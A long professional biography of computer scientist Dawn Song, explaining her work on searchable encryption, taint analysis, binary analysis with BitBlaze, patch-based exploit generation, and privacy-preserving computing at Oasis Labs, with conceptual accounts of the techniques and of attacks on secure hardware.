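# Dawn Song: a professional biography

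## Education and first faculty post, 1996 to 2007

Dawn Song is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. She became known for her work in computer security and now works mainly on the safety and security of AI. The show notes for *Dawn Song* (2025), an episode of the Association for Computing Machinery's podcast ACM ByteCast, list her as a professor of computer science, founder of the company Oasis Labs and co-director of Berkeley's Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (Berkeley RDI). The degrees and early posts below come from profiles by two of her funders, the MacArthur Foundation's *Dawn Song* and the Guggenheim Foundation's *Dawn Song*.

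- 1996: bachelor's degree in physics, Tsinghua University
- 1999: master's degree in computer science, Carnegie Mellon University
- 2002: doctorate in computer science, UC Berkeley
- 2002 to 2007: assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon
- 2007 onward: faculty member, UC Berkeley
- 2010: MacArthur Fellowship
- 2018: co-founds Oasis Labs, which uses a blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep, so that no single party can alter it alone) to protect private data
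- 2024: co-founds Virtue AI, an AI security company
- June 2026: joins Meta as a vice president of AI research; by early October Meta is parting with the people it hired from Virtue AI

### An opponent who picks the input

Most engineering guards against bad luck, but computer security assumes an opponent. If a program fails on one input in a billion and inputs arrive at random, hardly anyone will notice. An attacker will look for that one input and send it every time, so the program's average behavior is a poor guide to how safe it is.

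Song told Lex Fridman on his podcast (*Dawn Song*, 2020) that calling a system secure means claiming that no attacks on it exist, and that this claim is not well defined because there are so many kinds of attack. Researchers can prove that a piece of code is free of one class of error, such as the misuse of memory, but the same code may still leak secrets to someone who only watches how it behaves.

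Four terms recur throughout her work: vulnerability, exploit, patch and malware. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do what it should not. Old versions of ATPhttpd, a small web server on which she later tested one of her tools, had such a flaw. They put the name of the requested file into a fixed-size area of memory, even when the name was too long to fit. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability, such as a request for a file with a name so long that it spills over and replaces the address of the code that the server will run next. A patch is a change that removes the vulnerability, such as a check on the length of the name. Malware is software written to do harm, such as a worm, which spreads by itself from machine to machine, often by means of an exploit.

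### From physics to security

Song came to computer science from physics. She said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that one day, in the library at Tsinghua, she was very excited to realize how much of the world she could derive from a few simple laws. Programming was a sideline. One summer she taught herself C from a book and immediately wrote two games, including a three-dimensional Tetris that was extremely hard to play.

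Song moved to the United States for a doctorate in physics at Cornell but left after a year. She did not enjoy writing the simulations that research in theoretical physics required, some of them in the old scientific language Fortran, and many of the senior students were leaving for Wall Street. She reasoned that if she was going to write programs, she might as well switch to computer science, where she could program an idea and see it run without waiting for someone else's experiment. She entered the doctoral program at Carnegie Mellon.

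Security was then a small field, and she expected it to matter more. She told the organizers of a security conference that she also chose it because it has deep theory and immediate practical use, and because security is always the security *of* something, such as an operating system or a network, so it leads into every other part of computing (Iskander, *Professor Dawn Song*, 2018). The topics she lists for the following decade are similarly broad, ranging from cryptography to worms.

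Song studied under J. D. (Doug) Tygar, who worked on cryptography, privacy and the usability of security tools. The University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam Justin Douglas Tygar* (2020) lists her among his former students. Tygar left Carnegie Mellon for Berkeley in 1998. Song took her master's degree at Carnegie Mellon in 1999 and finished her doctorate at Berkeley, so she probably followed him. In 2000, Song and Tygar wrote a paper with Adrian Perrig and Ran Canetti on how the receivers of a broadcast can check who sent it even when some data is lost. The paper won a test-of-time award from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, twenty years later.

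Song's thesis was about security protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages by which computers prove who they are or agree on a secret key. Experts designed these by hand, slowly, and often got them wrong. Song (2002) presented Athena, a set of tools to automate this work, in *Automatic Tools for Building Secure Systems*, a talk at Princeton that March. Athena included an analyzer for protocols, a generator that produces new ones, and a code generator that turns a design into a working program. The code generator matters because a sound design doesn't help if the programmer implements something slightly different.

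### Searching text that the server cannot read

Her best-known work as a student is a method for searching encrypted data on an untrusted server, which Song, Wagner and Perrig (2000) presented in *Practical Techniques for Searches on Encrypted Data*. Suppose Alice encrypts her email before storing it on Bob's server. To find the messages that contain the word "urgent", she would ordinarily have to download the whole archive or give Bob the key. The method lets Bob do the search for her without the key. All three researchers were at Berkeley at the time, and David Wagner, a cryptographer, later joined the faculty there.

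They hide each word under a mask that looks random but contains a pattern, which Bob can test for only if Alice gives him the right key. They apply the mask with XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same mask again removes it. Each word is *n* bits long, and *m* of those bits serve as the check. Alice encrypts a word in four steps.

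1. She encrypts the word by itself with a secret key, always in the same way, so that "urgent" gives the same result wherever it occurs. Call the result X, and its first *n − m* bits L.
2. For this position in the document she generates a fresh string S of *n − m* random-looking bits.
3. From L and another secret key she derives a key *k*, which is therefore particular to the word. She feeds S and *k* into a keyed scrambling function F, which returns *m* bits.
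4. The mask is S followed by F(*k*, S). She XORs it with X and stores the result.

To search for "urgent", Alice sends Bob X, the encrypted form of the word, and the word's key *k*. Bob never sees the word itself. He XORs X with every item in the archive. If the item is "urgent", X cancels and leaves the mask, so applying F with key *k* to the mask's first part gives exactly its last *m* bits. If the item is another word, the result fails this test except by chance.

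This example uses eight-bit words and a three-bit check. Let X be 10110011, S be 01101, and F(*k*, S) be 110. The mask is S followed by F(*k*, S), or 01101110, and Alice stores its XOR with X, 11011101. Bob XORs this with X to recover the mask, computes F(*k*, 01101) = 110, and finds that it matches the mask's last three bits.

Step 3 uses only L so that Alice can decrypt a word she does not already know. She could not do this in an earlier version in the same paper, which derived the key from all of X. With X split, she can regenerate S from her secret seed, remove it to get L, derive *k* from L, and then unmask the rest.

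Each stored word has about a 1 in 2^*m* chance of matching falsely, where *m* is the length of the check in bits. With a million stored words and a 32-bit check, a false match would occur about once in every 4,300 searches (2^32 / 1,000,000). With a 16-bit check, there would be about 15 per search. Alice discards false matches when she decrypts the results, so they only use extra bandwidth.

A longer check leaves fewer bits for S, however, and the security proof fails once values of S start to repeat. Song and colleagues put the safe size of an archive at roughly 2^((*n − m*)/2) words. For 64-bit words with a 32-bit check, that is only about 65,000 words, so an archive of a million words needs longer blocks. Blocks of 128 bits raise the limit to around 2^48 words, far more than such an archive needs.

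Bob learns nothing from the stored text alone. From one search he learns where the hidden word occurs, and the proof shows that he can learn nothing about the other positions from the key he has received. He learns more as searches add up, because the same word always produces the same X and *k*. He can see when Alice repeats a query and which messages each query returns. Song and colleagues acknowledged that if Bob handles too many searches, he may begin to work out the contents by statistics. They suggested that Alice re-encrypt and reshuffle everything from time to time, which is a lot of work for someone with a large mailbox.

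Later cryptographers worked on both the speed and the leak. Curtmola, Garay and colleagues (2006), in *Searchable Symmetric Encryption*, pointed out that the 2000 scheme came with a proof that it was secure encryption, but not that it was secure *searchable* encryption, which has to account for what the searches reveal. It was also slow, since Bob must scan every word. Eu-Jin Goh, and then Yan-Cheng Chang and Michael Mitzenmacher, gave each document its own index, so the work grew with the number of documents. Curtmola and colleagues built one encrypted index for the whole collection, with a hidden list of documents for each word, so the work grew only with the number of matching documents.

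They defined the leak but did not stop it. Seny Kamara, one of the four, explains in Brown University's *How to Search on Encrypted Data* that their schemes reveal the access pattern (which documents a search returns) and the search pattern (whether a query is a repeat). He adds that under their security definition nothing else may leak, even if the attacker chooses each query based on earlier results. Kamara admits that nobody had a good way to tell reasonable leakage from unreasonable. An older technique called oblivious RAM also hides the access pattern, but it requires considerably more computation and more messages back and forth. Kamara recommends it where the data is small enough.

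The permitted leak can expose Alice's searches. Suppose Bob already knows much of her mail, and knows that only one word occurs in exactly 417 messages. If a query returns 417 results, he can tell which word she searched for. Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz (2020), in *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks*, argued that two famous attacks of this general type, from 2012 and 2015, rested on assumptions that limit them in practice. But they also designed four new attacks that need much weaker assumptions.

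Archives that change raise a further difficulty because, in the 2000 scheme, Bob can keep an old search request and try it on every message that Alice later adds under the same keys. Newer designs aim for forward and backward privacy, which is meant to break this link between searches and updates. According to *Leakage-Abuse Attacks Against Forward and Backward Private Searchable Symmetric Encryption* (2023), whether this property also protects against leakage attacks was still underexplored. Cryptographers were therefore still studying the question that Song and her co-authors had raised in half a page at the end of their paper more than two decades earlier.

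### Following an attacker's data through a program

At Carnegie Mellon, Song began studying computer worms. CodeRed and Slammer had infected hundreds of thousands of machines within hours or even minutes, much faster than anyone could study the exploit and write a filter for it. Many existing defenses were of no use because they required recompiling the program, and most victims ran commercial software for which defenders had no source code.

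In 2005 Song and James Newsome, also at Carnegie Mellon, proposed a way to detect attempts to hijack a program. To hijack a program, an attacker has to get their own data into a place where only the program's own values belong. The method in *Dynamic Taint Analysis* marks all data from outside the program as "tainted" and tracks where it ends up. Computer scientists had studied the flow of information through programs for some thirty years, but using it to catch exploits in ordinary machine code as the program runs was new.

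Their tool, TaintCheck, runs the program inside an emulator so that it can add its own instructions around the program's. It marks every byte that arrives over the network as tainted. A copy is tainted if any byte of the original was, and the result of arithmetic is tainted if any input was. Constants in the program's own code stay untainted. TaintCheck raises an alarm when the program is about to use tainted data as the address of the next code to run, or as a format string, a template for printed output that an attacker can abuse to write into memory.

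In the ATPhttpd case, the long file name arrives over the network, so all of it is tainted. It overflows its space and replaces the return address. TaintCheck deliberately does not react yet, because without source code it is often impossible to tell a legitimate write from a bad one. When the server tries to jump to the new address, TaintCheck finds that the address came from the network and raises the alarm.

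TaintCheck caught every attack that Newsome and Song tried, including real exploits against three servers and several attacks on small vulnerable programs they had written. They tested few attacks, and the evidence on false alarms is stronger. In its normal setting, TaintCheck raised no false alarms on fifteen ordinary programs or on a replay of 158,855 real queries to Princeton University's name server (the machine that translates internet names into addresses). When they also marked data from files, the editor vim and the browser Firebird set off false alarms because of their own configuration files.

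Programs ran 1.5 to 40 times slower under TaintCheck. Compressing a 15-megabyte package took 305 seconds instead of 8.2, although the emulator alone accounted for a threefold slowdown. A small web page took about 25 milliseconds instead of one, which few visitors would notice, and for large pages network time masked most of the delay. Because TaintCheck was too slow to run on every server, Newsome and Song proposed sending only a fraction of the traffic through it and using the attacks it detected to write filters for everyone else. The tool records where tainted data came from, so it can identify the bytes of the message that took control of the program, and some of those bytes can serve as the worm's signature.

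The paper describes ways to evade TaintCheck. Suppose a program contains the rule "if x is 0, set y to 0; if x is 1, set y to 1", and so on. This copies x into y, but every value of y comes from a constant in the code, so the taint disappears. Microsoft's web server did something similar when it translated characters using a lookup table. A news server called innd wrote network data to disk and read it back, which also removes the taint unless the user tells TaintCheck to distrust files. Marking more data as tainted would close such gaps, but programs constantly make decisions based on outside data, and an alarm on every such decision would be useless.

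After its early use against worms, the method was applied to other tasks, including malware analysis, vulnerability discovery and test-case generation, according to the *Test of Time Award* citation from the NDSS Symposium, which published the paper. By the symposium's count, the paper has been cited 1,759 times, the second most for any NDSS paper from 1995 to 2010.

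## Return to Berkeley, binary analysis and honors

Song moved from Carnegie Mellon to Berkeley in 2007 and took much of her research group's work with her. The main product of that work was BitBlaze, a set of tools for finding out what a program does from its executable alone. Some of the group moved gradually. *Crash analysis with BitBlaze* (Miller, Caballero and colleagues, 2010), which described the tools, still listed Carnegie Mellon as a joint affiliation for three of her Berkeley co-authors.

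### Reading a program without its source

Binary analysis means working out what a program does from its machine code, without the source code its programmers wrote. Defenders need it for malware and commercial software, which usually come without source code. It also has an advantage over reading source code, which Song summarized in *BitBlaze*, a 2009 talk, as "Binary is truthful." The machine code is what actually runs, and the compiler that produces it can introduce behavior that nobody would find in the source.

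Machine code lacks nearly everything that makes source code readable. In source code, a programmer declares that a variable holds a file name and has room for a set number of characters. Machine code has only memory, a long row of numbered bytes. Nothing marks where the file name should stop, so an overflow looks like any other write.

Instructions also have side effects that do not appear in their text. Miller and colleagues give an example with three instructions: add b to a, shift a left by x places, and jump elsewhere if the zero flag is on. The zero flag is a bit the processor switches on when a result is zero. The addition always updates it, but the shift leaves it unchanged when x is 0. So the value of x determines whether the jump depends on the addition or on the shift. The manuals for this family of processors weighed more than 11 pounds.

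Binary analysis also differs from the usual defense of the time, which compared files and network traffic with byte patterns from known malware. Pattern matching is fast, but it catches only attacks that someone has already seen, and an attacker can change the bytes of an attack without changing its effect. By 2006, free tools made such changes automatically.

### How BitBlaze works

BitBlaze takes a program in machine code and usually an input to run it on, such as a message just used to attack a server. It has three main parts.

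TEMU runs the program inside an imitation of an entire computer, including the operating system, and can record every instruction along with the values it read and wrote. It also tracks tainted data, as Song's earlier tool TaintCheck did, but can follow the data through disk files and lookup tables, where TaintCheck lost it.

Vine translates the machine code, or TEMU's recording of it, into a small language that makes every side effect explicit. For example, the zero flag becomes an ordinary variable. Later stages of analysis then need to handle only this language, not the hundreds of instructions of a real processor.

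Rudder uses a technique called symbolic execution to find inputs that nobody has tried. It treats the input as a set of unknowns and collects the conditions that held at each branch of the run. If a web server checks that the first byte is G and the second is E, those are the first two conditions. Every input that meets all the conditions follows the same path. Rudder then reverses one condition and passes the list to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas. The solver's answer is an input that sends the program down a different path. The team later replaced Rudder with two newer tools.

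Running a program and reading its code make up for each other's weaknesses. Running it shows exactly what happened, but only on one path. Reading the code covers many paths, but is hard when the program computes a jump's destination as it runs, or when malware unpacks hidden code. The combination was slow, however. Recording one run of a program as large as Adobe Reader could take several hours.

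### One attack in, a filter out

A company may need days or weeks to write and distribute a patch, but a filter in front of the server can block attacks in the meantime. In 2006, before the move, Song and her colleagues worked out how to generate such filters, and doing so became one of the main uses of BitBlaze. *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, by David Brumley, Newsome and colleagues, describes the technique. Brumley, then at Carnegie Mellon, was one of Song's closest collaborators in this period.

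They began by defining what a filter ought to block. Let P be the program and *c* a test for one type of error, such as a write outside the memory that the program has reserved. The exploits are then the set

L = { x : running P on x triggers *c* }.

A perfect filter blocks every input in L and nothing else, and it has to do so without running P.

Their example is a small program that accepts requests beginning with "g" or "G". It skips any spaces and copies the web address that follows into a four-byte space without checking the length. An attacker sends "g /AAAA", whose five-character address is too long for the space.

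1. A detector such as TaintCheck catches the attack. The defender supplies the message, a recording of the run and the test *c*.
2. The system finds the first unsafe instruction, which here is the one that writes the fifth character.
3. It keeps only the instructions that can lead from reading the message to that point, and inserts the test *c* there. The result is a cut-down program that classifies any message as an exploit or as harmless.
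4. It converts the cut-down program into a form that is quicker to check, such as a text pattern.

The pattern for this example is a "g" or "G", then any number of spaces, then at least five characters that are not spaces. It contains no slash and no letter A, because the program never tests for them. If the attacker replaces all five characters, the filter will still block the message, whereas a filter that had learned to look for "/AAAA" would miss it.

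The fourth step loses some accuracy. The cut-down program can be exact, but it contains loops and might never finish. The system can instead write out each loop a fixed number of times, which guarantees an answer but misses attacks that need more rounds. Text patterns are the fastest to check, but they cannot verify a checksum or compare two numbers within a message. Brumley and colleagues noted that no form simpler than a full program can avoid both false alarms and misses in every case. They preferred missing some attacks to blocking legitimate users.

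Brumley and colleagues tested the method on two real servers. One was ATPhttpd, on which Newsome and Song had tested TaintCheck. The system produced a filter from one sample attack in a little over a second. The filter ignored capitalization and nearly all the bytes of the attacker's own code, and they called it almost perfect. But it covered only the path that the sample had taken. It matched requests beginning with "get", although "head" would also work, and it required slashes in a few fixed places where the sample had them. By their own list of conditions, a sufficiently long file name without those slashes would exploit the server and get past the filter.

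Analyzing more paths would let the filter catch more variants of an attack, but they managed this only for small made-up programs such as the one above, because the library functions in the real servers were too large for their prototype. The other server was BIND, a widely used name server, and its filter raised no false alarms on 1,000,000 real requests. This result is good evidence that such filters leave ordinary traffic alone, but weaker evidence that they stop every variant of an attack.

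Song's group used the same platform for more than a dozen other tasks. One tool extracted code hidden in malware by compression or encryption. Another inferred the format of undocumented network messages from how a program processed them. Volunteers on the Samba project had spent ten years doing this by hand for one Microsoft protocol. The group also found six bugs that a defender could use to shut down or take over malware from four common families.

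BitBlaze impressed people outside universities. In the OpenRCE discussion *Researches*, the reverse engineer Rolf Rolles (2008) wrote that he had mostly ignored academic security research because it seemed to miss the point, but "I was wrong; BitBlaze is proof." Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University told MIT Technology Review (2009) that such work had previously required highly specialized manual labor.

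### What a patch gives away

Anyone who receives a patch has both the flawed program and the repaired one, and the difference between them points to the flaw. Security practitioners had long compared the two by hand, sometimes to write exploits. In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam, Song and a fourth co-author asked in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* whether a computer could write exploits this way, and how quickly.

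They studied only flaws in which a program accepts input that it should reject, and only patches that add the missing check. Their system produced an exploit for each of five flaws in Microsoft software, including three for which they knew of no published exploit. The times below are the fastest for each flaw and include comparing the unpatched and patched versions.

| Microsoft component | Effect of the exploit | Time |
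| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter for ASP.NET websites | Reads files in protected folders | 28 seconds |
| Windows graphics library | Crash, or takeover after repeated attempts | 2 minutes |
| Handling of PNG images | Crash, or takeover after repeated attempts | 2 minutes |
| IGMP, a networking component | Freezes the whole machine | 3 minutes |
| Memory routine that web pages can reach through Internet Explorer | Crash, or takeover after repeated attempts | 6 minutes |

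These times matter because updates do not reach everyone at once. Companies stagger them to avoid overloading their servers, and an earlier study found that it took about 24 hours for 80% of the machines using Windows Update to check for a new patch. The first people to receive a patch could therefore use a fast worm to attack most other users before they could download it.

Brumley and colleagues suggested three remedies. A company could disguise its changes, though a better comparison tool might still find them. It could distribute patches faster by having users' machines pass them on to each other, but this might still not be fast enough. Or it could send out encrypted patches and publish a short key once most machines had them, so that everyone could install them at the same time. Offline machines would still go unpatched, and users would have to wait for a repair already on their computers.

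In *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), the security company Errata Security called the paper overstated, objecting that a working exploit takes many steps and the system automated one of them, only in certain cases. Brumley and colleagues did define "exploit" broadly, as any input that makes a program break a stated safety rule, so a crash counts. The objection is weaker for the website filter and the networking component, where the generated input did the full damage, although the researchers had to confirm this by hand. It is stronger for the other three flaws, where the first result was a crash. The sample was also small, at five flaws, and none of the three versions of the analysis worked on all of them.

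Song replied in the 2009 talk that a security design must make a conservative estimate of what attackers can do. This seems right for the release of updates, because companies often release several patches together, and an attacker needs only one that reveals the flaw it fixes.

### WebBlaze and the Cyber Grand Challenge

WebBlaze was a sister project on the security of browsers and websites. In her slides for *WebBlaze*, Song asks, for example, whether browsers keep malicious advertisements away from the rest of a page, and whether browsers and servers interpret data the same way. They often interpreted it differently. Browsers of the time guessed a file's type from its first few bytes, and each had its own rules. Firefox 3 treated any file beginning with "GIF8" as a GIF image, while Chrome required "GIF87a" or "GIF89a". If a website accepts an upload as a harmless picture but a visitor's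 browser treats it as a web page, the browser may run an attacker's code. Microsoft kept the source code of Internet Explorer 7 private, so Song's group used BitBlaze to extract its rules from the program itself.

MIT Technology Review reported that Chrome had incorporated technology from Song's research. Fortune wrote in 2011 that designers of mainstream browsers had used the WebBlaze approach and that her team was preparing commercial versions of both platforms. She also founded a company, Ensighta, in these years.

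DARPA, the US military's research agency, later held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the qualifying round, according to DARPA, each machine had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. Human experts in similar contests usually get 48 hours for about 10. Song's team, CodeJitsu, was one of seven to reach the final. MIT Lincoln Laboratory lists her as one of the team's four leaders, with George Candea, Chao Zhang and Heng Yin, who had worked on BitBlaze. It describes the team's system as based on automated binary analysis and hardening (changing a program to make it more difficult to attack).

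The seven machines competed in Las Vegas in August 2016 for nearly $4 million in prizes. DARPA named Mayhem the winner in *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). Mayhem came from ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company Brumley had co-founded. The teams TECHx and Shellphish placed second and third (DARPA, 2016), so CodeJitsu finished outside the top three.

### The MacArthur Fellowship

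In September 2010 Song received a MacArthur Fellowship, often called a "genius grant". It paid $500,000 over five years, and she did not have to report how she used it. Candidates cannot apply but are proposed by anonymous nominators, and an anonymous committee of about a dozen people recommends the winners to the foundation's board. The MacArthur Foundation's *2010 MacArthur Fellows Announced* (2010) gives the number of recipients that year as 23, while a Carnegie Mellon article by Elizabeth Shestak gives it as 22.

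The foundation chose Song mainly for her work on binary analysis. In its profile, it praises her for studying patterns that apply to whole classes of vulnerability, while others looked for the single mistake behind each break-in. It cites the filters, the patch study and an efficient cryptographic algorithm that protects sensitive data even after an attacker gets past a system's first defenses. The foundation does not name the algorithm, but her method for searching encrypted data fits the description.

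According to the profile, she showed that automatically generated exploits can sometimes get around the patch itself. That claim goes further than the 2008 study, in which Brumley and colleagues set out to find inputs that harm the old version of a program but are safe on the new one.

### Other honors

Song received her earliest awards for her promise as a young researcher. They include the Sloan Research Fellowship and the National Science Foundation's CAREER award, which both go to people near the start of a university career. MIT Technology Review named her to the TR35, its list of 35 innovators under 35, in 2009 for BitBlaze. Her MacArthur Fellowship was also partly for her potential, which is one of the foundation's selection criteria.

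Established colleagues also chose Song for honors such as the Guggenheim Fellowship, which goes to people who already have a substantial record. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) made her a Fellow in 2019 for contributions to security and privacy, and she is a Fellow of the IEEE. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Dawn X. Song* records her 2025 election in the computer science section.

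Test-of-time awards are better evidence of influence than best-paper awards. Conferences give them many years after publication, when it is clear whether other researchers used the work, while best-paper awards reflect what reviewers thought when the paper was new. *Dynamic Taint Analysis*, the TaintCheck paper, won a test-of-time award from the NDSS Symposium. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, credits Song with more than ten awards of the two kinds combined, so the total does not show how many of her papers had lasting influence.

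Schmidt Sciences named Song an AI2050 Senior Fellow in 2025. The fellowship funds her proposed project to build AI tools that write code together with a precise statement of what the code should do and a mathematical proof that it does so.

### Is she the most cited scholar in computer security?

Several biographies, including those from Schmidt Sciences and the Singapore Conference on AI (2023), call Song the most cited scholar in computer security. Both of these attribute the claim to an award from AMiner, a service that indexes and ranks academic publications. Neither gives the number of citations, the years they cover or the journals and conferences that AMiner counted. These details could affect the ranking, because a count over a whole career favors older researchers, and a count that includes her papers on machine learning would give a different result from one limited to security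 conferences.

Other rankings confirm that researchers cite her heavily, but not that she ranks first. AcademicInfluence.com, which measures "influence" rather than citations alone, places her third in the world in cybersecurity. The site is not very reliable about her, since it lists her master's degree as from Berkeley instead of Carnegie Mellon and ranks her 75th in the world in criminal justice.

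TU Berlin's *Normalized Top-100 Security Papers* has a clearer method, although it ranks papers, not people. It compares each paper's citations with the average for security papers of the same year, so older papers have no advantage. The paper on searching encrypted data is 15th, with 5,369 citations. In another copy of the list, from MLSEC, her 2021 paper with Nicholas Carlini and others on extracting training data from language models is 8th. It had only 1,878 citations because it was much newer. The claim that she is the most cited of all rests only on AMiner's ranking.

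## Companies and the months at Meta

Song has started four companies while working at Berkeley. Ensighta Security and Menlo Security dealt with attacks on ordinary software, Oasis Labs with the control of private data, and Virtue AI with the security of AI systems.

### Ensighta and Menlo Security

Smith's *Dawn of a New Age in Data Control* dates Ensighta to 2008 and reports that the security company FireEye bought it four years later for $3.2 million. By 2011 Song's team was preparing commercial versions of BitBlaze and WebBlaze, so Ensighta was probably meant to sell them, though its exact product is less clear.

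In October 2013 FireEye launched a service that checks Android apps. *FireEye Introduces Threat Protection for Android Mobile Devices* (Eddy, 2013) quotes Song, by then a FireEye fellow, in support of it. The service ran each app in a controlled environment and recorded what the app did, instead of looking for byte patterns from known malware. BitBlaze had analyzed unknown programs in a similar way. Ensighta's work may have gone into the service, but Eddy does not mention the company.

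Song co-founded Menlo Security with other Berkeley alumni in 2013, according to Smith. Menlo opens web pages on a remote machine and sends the user only a safe version of what they display, so any malicious code runs on that machine instead of the user's computer.

### Lending data without giving it up

Song founded Oasis Labs in 2018 with Bobby Jaros, Noah Johnson and Raymond Cheng. Smith puts its early funding at $45 million, from investors including a16z crypto, Accel and Binance.

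Song's argument starts from the fact that anyone who receives a copy of a medical record can keep it and use it for something else, whereas someone who lends out a car gets it back. People therefore have to choose between keeping their data to themselves and losing control of it, and companies face much the same choice with the data they hold. Song calls this a false trade-off. She wants people to own their data, decide who may compute on it and for what purpose, and receive some of the revenue.

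Ownership fits some data poorly. A person who sells access to their genome also reveals a good deal about their siblings, who have not agreed to the sale. One person's records are rarely worth much alone, so the payments might be small. The technical half of Song's argument, that others can use data without getting a copy, does not depend on the payments.

Oasis Labs quickly went from describing blockchain as its product to describing it as one part of its product. Around autumn 2018, CITRIS, a University of California research institute, described the company as a team working on the performance, security and privacy problems that held back blockchains. By 2019 it was building "privacy-first cloud computing on blockchain", according to USENIX's *Dawn Song, Oasis Labs and University of California, Berkeley*. The theme of Orchid's podcast episode *Dawn Song, CEO of Oasis Labs* (2020) was a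 "responsible data economy".

Some of the ideas came from work for Uber, which had faced criticism over its employees' access to riders' trips. Johnson, Song and Joseph Near studied 8.1 million database queries that Uber's analysts had written, and built a tool that answers such queries while protecting individuals. Song told Smith that analysts could still do their jobs with such a system but could not give out information about an individual rider.

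### A statistic from patient records

Smith reports that Oasis worked with Stanford's medical center on a project that let patients share retinal data with researchers. A similar, made-up case shows what the company's three main technologies do. A hospital has records on 10,000 diabetic patients, and a researcher wants to know how many have retinal damage. The true answer is 1,204. The hospital does not want the researcher, or the cloud company whose machine does the counting, to see any patient's record.

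A **trusted execution environment** is a sealed part of a processor that computes on data the machine's owner cannot read. Intel's best-known version is SGX, and engineers call one sealed area an enclave. The processor decrypts the records only inside the enclave and encrypts anything it moves out to ordinary memory. Before handing over the key to its records, the hospital asks for an attestation, a statement of exactly which program the enclave is running. The processor signs this statement with its own secret key. If the hospital has approved that program, it sends the key to the records.

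The enclave hides the records from the cloud company, but it releases whatever the program is written to output. Suppose the researcher asks how many of the 10,000 patients have retinal damage, and then asks for the same count without a patient named Maria. If the answers are 1,204 and 1,203, the researcher can tell that Maria has retinal damage, even though the enclave worked perfectly.

**Differential privacy.** This is a limit on how much any answer can depend on one person. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ only in one patient, and let M be a procedure that involves some chance. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

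P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, each answer is almost as likely without Maria's record as with it. For a count, one patient changes the result by at most 1, so the program can meet the definition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the scale is 10, and the noise stays within 30 of zero about 95% of the time. The researcher might receive 1,217 instead of 1,204, which is accurate enough for most studies. Maria's presence makes any answer at most 10.5% more likely, since e^0.1 is about 1.105.

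If the researcher could ask both questions 10,000 times, with fresh noise each time, the averages would be precise enough for the difference between them to expose her again. The values of ε add up over successive questions, so the hospital limits their total, which is called the privacy budget. With a budget of 1, the program answers ten questions at ε = 0.1 and then stops.

Differential privacy does not hide the records from whoever runs the calculation, so the hospital still needs the enclave. It also does not prevent conclusions about groups. If the study finds that smokers suffer more retinal damage, an insurer can apply that finding to any smoker, including one who never took part.

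**Blockchain.** The program has to record how much of the budget it has used. An enclave usually stores such records encrypted on the machine's ordinary disk. The cloud company can't read or change them, but it can save a copy on the first day, let the researcher ask ten questions, and restart the program from the old copy. The program then has a full budget again and answers ten more.

A blockchain closes this gap. Each new block of entries in the shared record includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so no single party can quietly return to an earlier version. If the enclave must check the latest entry before it answers, the old copy is useless. But a blockchain does not keep data secret, because every computer in the network can read it. It also cannot verify that the hospital's records were correct.

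### Ekiden

In a 2018 paper, Cheng, Johnson, Song and colleagues described Ekiden, which combines sealed hardware with a blockchain to run smart contracts, programs whose rules a blockchain enforces. On Ethereum, the best-known smart contract network, every participating computer runs every program and sees all the data. This makes cheating difficult, but it is slow and leaves no privacy.

Ekiden divides the work between two groups of computers. Compute nodes run the programs inside enclaves, while consensus nodes maintain the blockchain and need no special hardware.

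1. The researcher encrypts the question so that only the approved program can read it, and sends it to a compute node.
2. The node fetches the program's latest state from the blockchain, including the remaining budget. The state is encrypted, and the enclave gets the key from a separate group of enclaves that manage keys.
3. The enclave computes the noisy count and subtracts 0.1 from the budget.
4. It encrypts the new state and sends it to the consensus nodes with proof that the right program produced it. They check the proof without repeating the calculation, and add the state to the record.
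5. Only when the enclave has evidence that the blockchain contains the new state does it release a readable answer.

Without the last step, the machine's owner could take the answer and cut the connection before the spending was recorded. Keeping the state on the blockchain also lets another compute node take over if the first one fails.

In tests, Ekiden handled about 600 times as many transactions as Ethereum's public network, with a delay 400 times shorter and at a thousandth of the cost. Much of the gain comes from running each program on only a few machines. The comparison somewhat favors Ekiden, because the researchers ran it on a small experimental network, while Ethereum had thousands of computers around the world.

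### The company, the network and the token

Oasis Labs is a private company that develops software. The Oasis Network is a public blockchain run by independent operators. Like Ekiden, it separates computing from record-keeping. The Oasis Protocol Foundation supports the network's development. ROSE is the network's token. Users pay fees in ROSE, and operators put it up as a deposit they can lose if they misbehave. Buying ROSE does not give the buyer a share of Oasis Labs.

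Accounts of the business often conflate the company with the network. Smith, for example, credits the company with launching the token and treats the network's partners as the company's. The partnerships Smith lists include one with Google's cloud business, an early project with BMW on differential privacy, and one with Meta on secure computing for AI, some years before Song went to work there.

The largest figures in Smith's profile concern cryptocurrency. A fund for projects on the network began with $160 million and reached $235 million in May 2022. YuzuSwap, an exchange on the network, had $323 million in trades within 24 hours of opening. It used Emerald, a part of the network that runs Ethereum programs cheaply but does not keep their data secret. Those sums are evidence of demand for cheap token trading in a boom, but they are very little evidence of whether hospitals or patients wanted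 to share data in the way Song proposed. The Stanford project is better evidence on that point, though it was a single collaboration.

### Attacks on sealed hardware

The design's weak point is its assumption that a machine's owner cannot see into the enclave. In 2018, the year Oasis Labs began, researchers showed that the Foreshadow attack could read secrets out of SGX, including the keys that sign attestations, by using a flaw in how Intel processors run instructions ahead of time. Intel issued fixes, but other researchers found new flaws. In 2022 a group of academics extracted the master key of Secret Network, another blockchain that relied on SGX, which would have let them read every private transaction its users had ever made.

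In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that targeted the memory chips instead. The attacker puts a small device, costing from about $50 to about $1,000, between the processor and its memory. Newer server processors always encrypt the same value at the same memory address in the same way, so someone watching the traffic can recognize repeats, much as the server in Song's scheme for searching encrypted data could recognize a repeated query.

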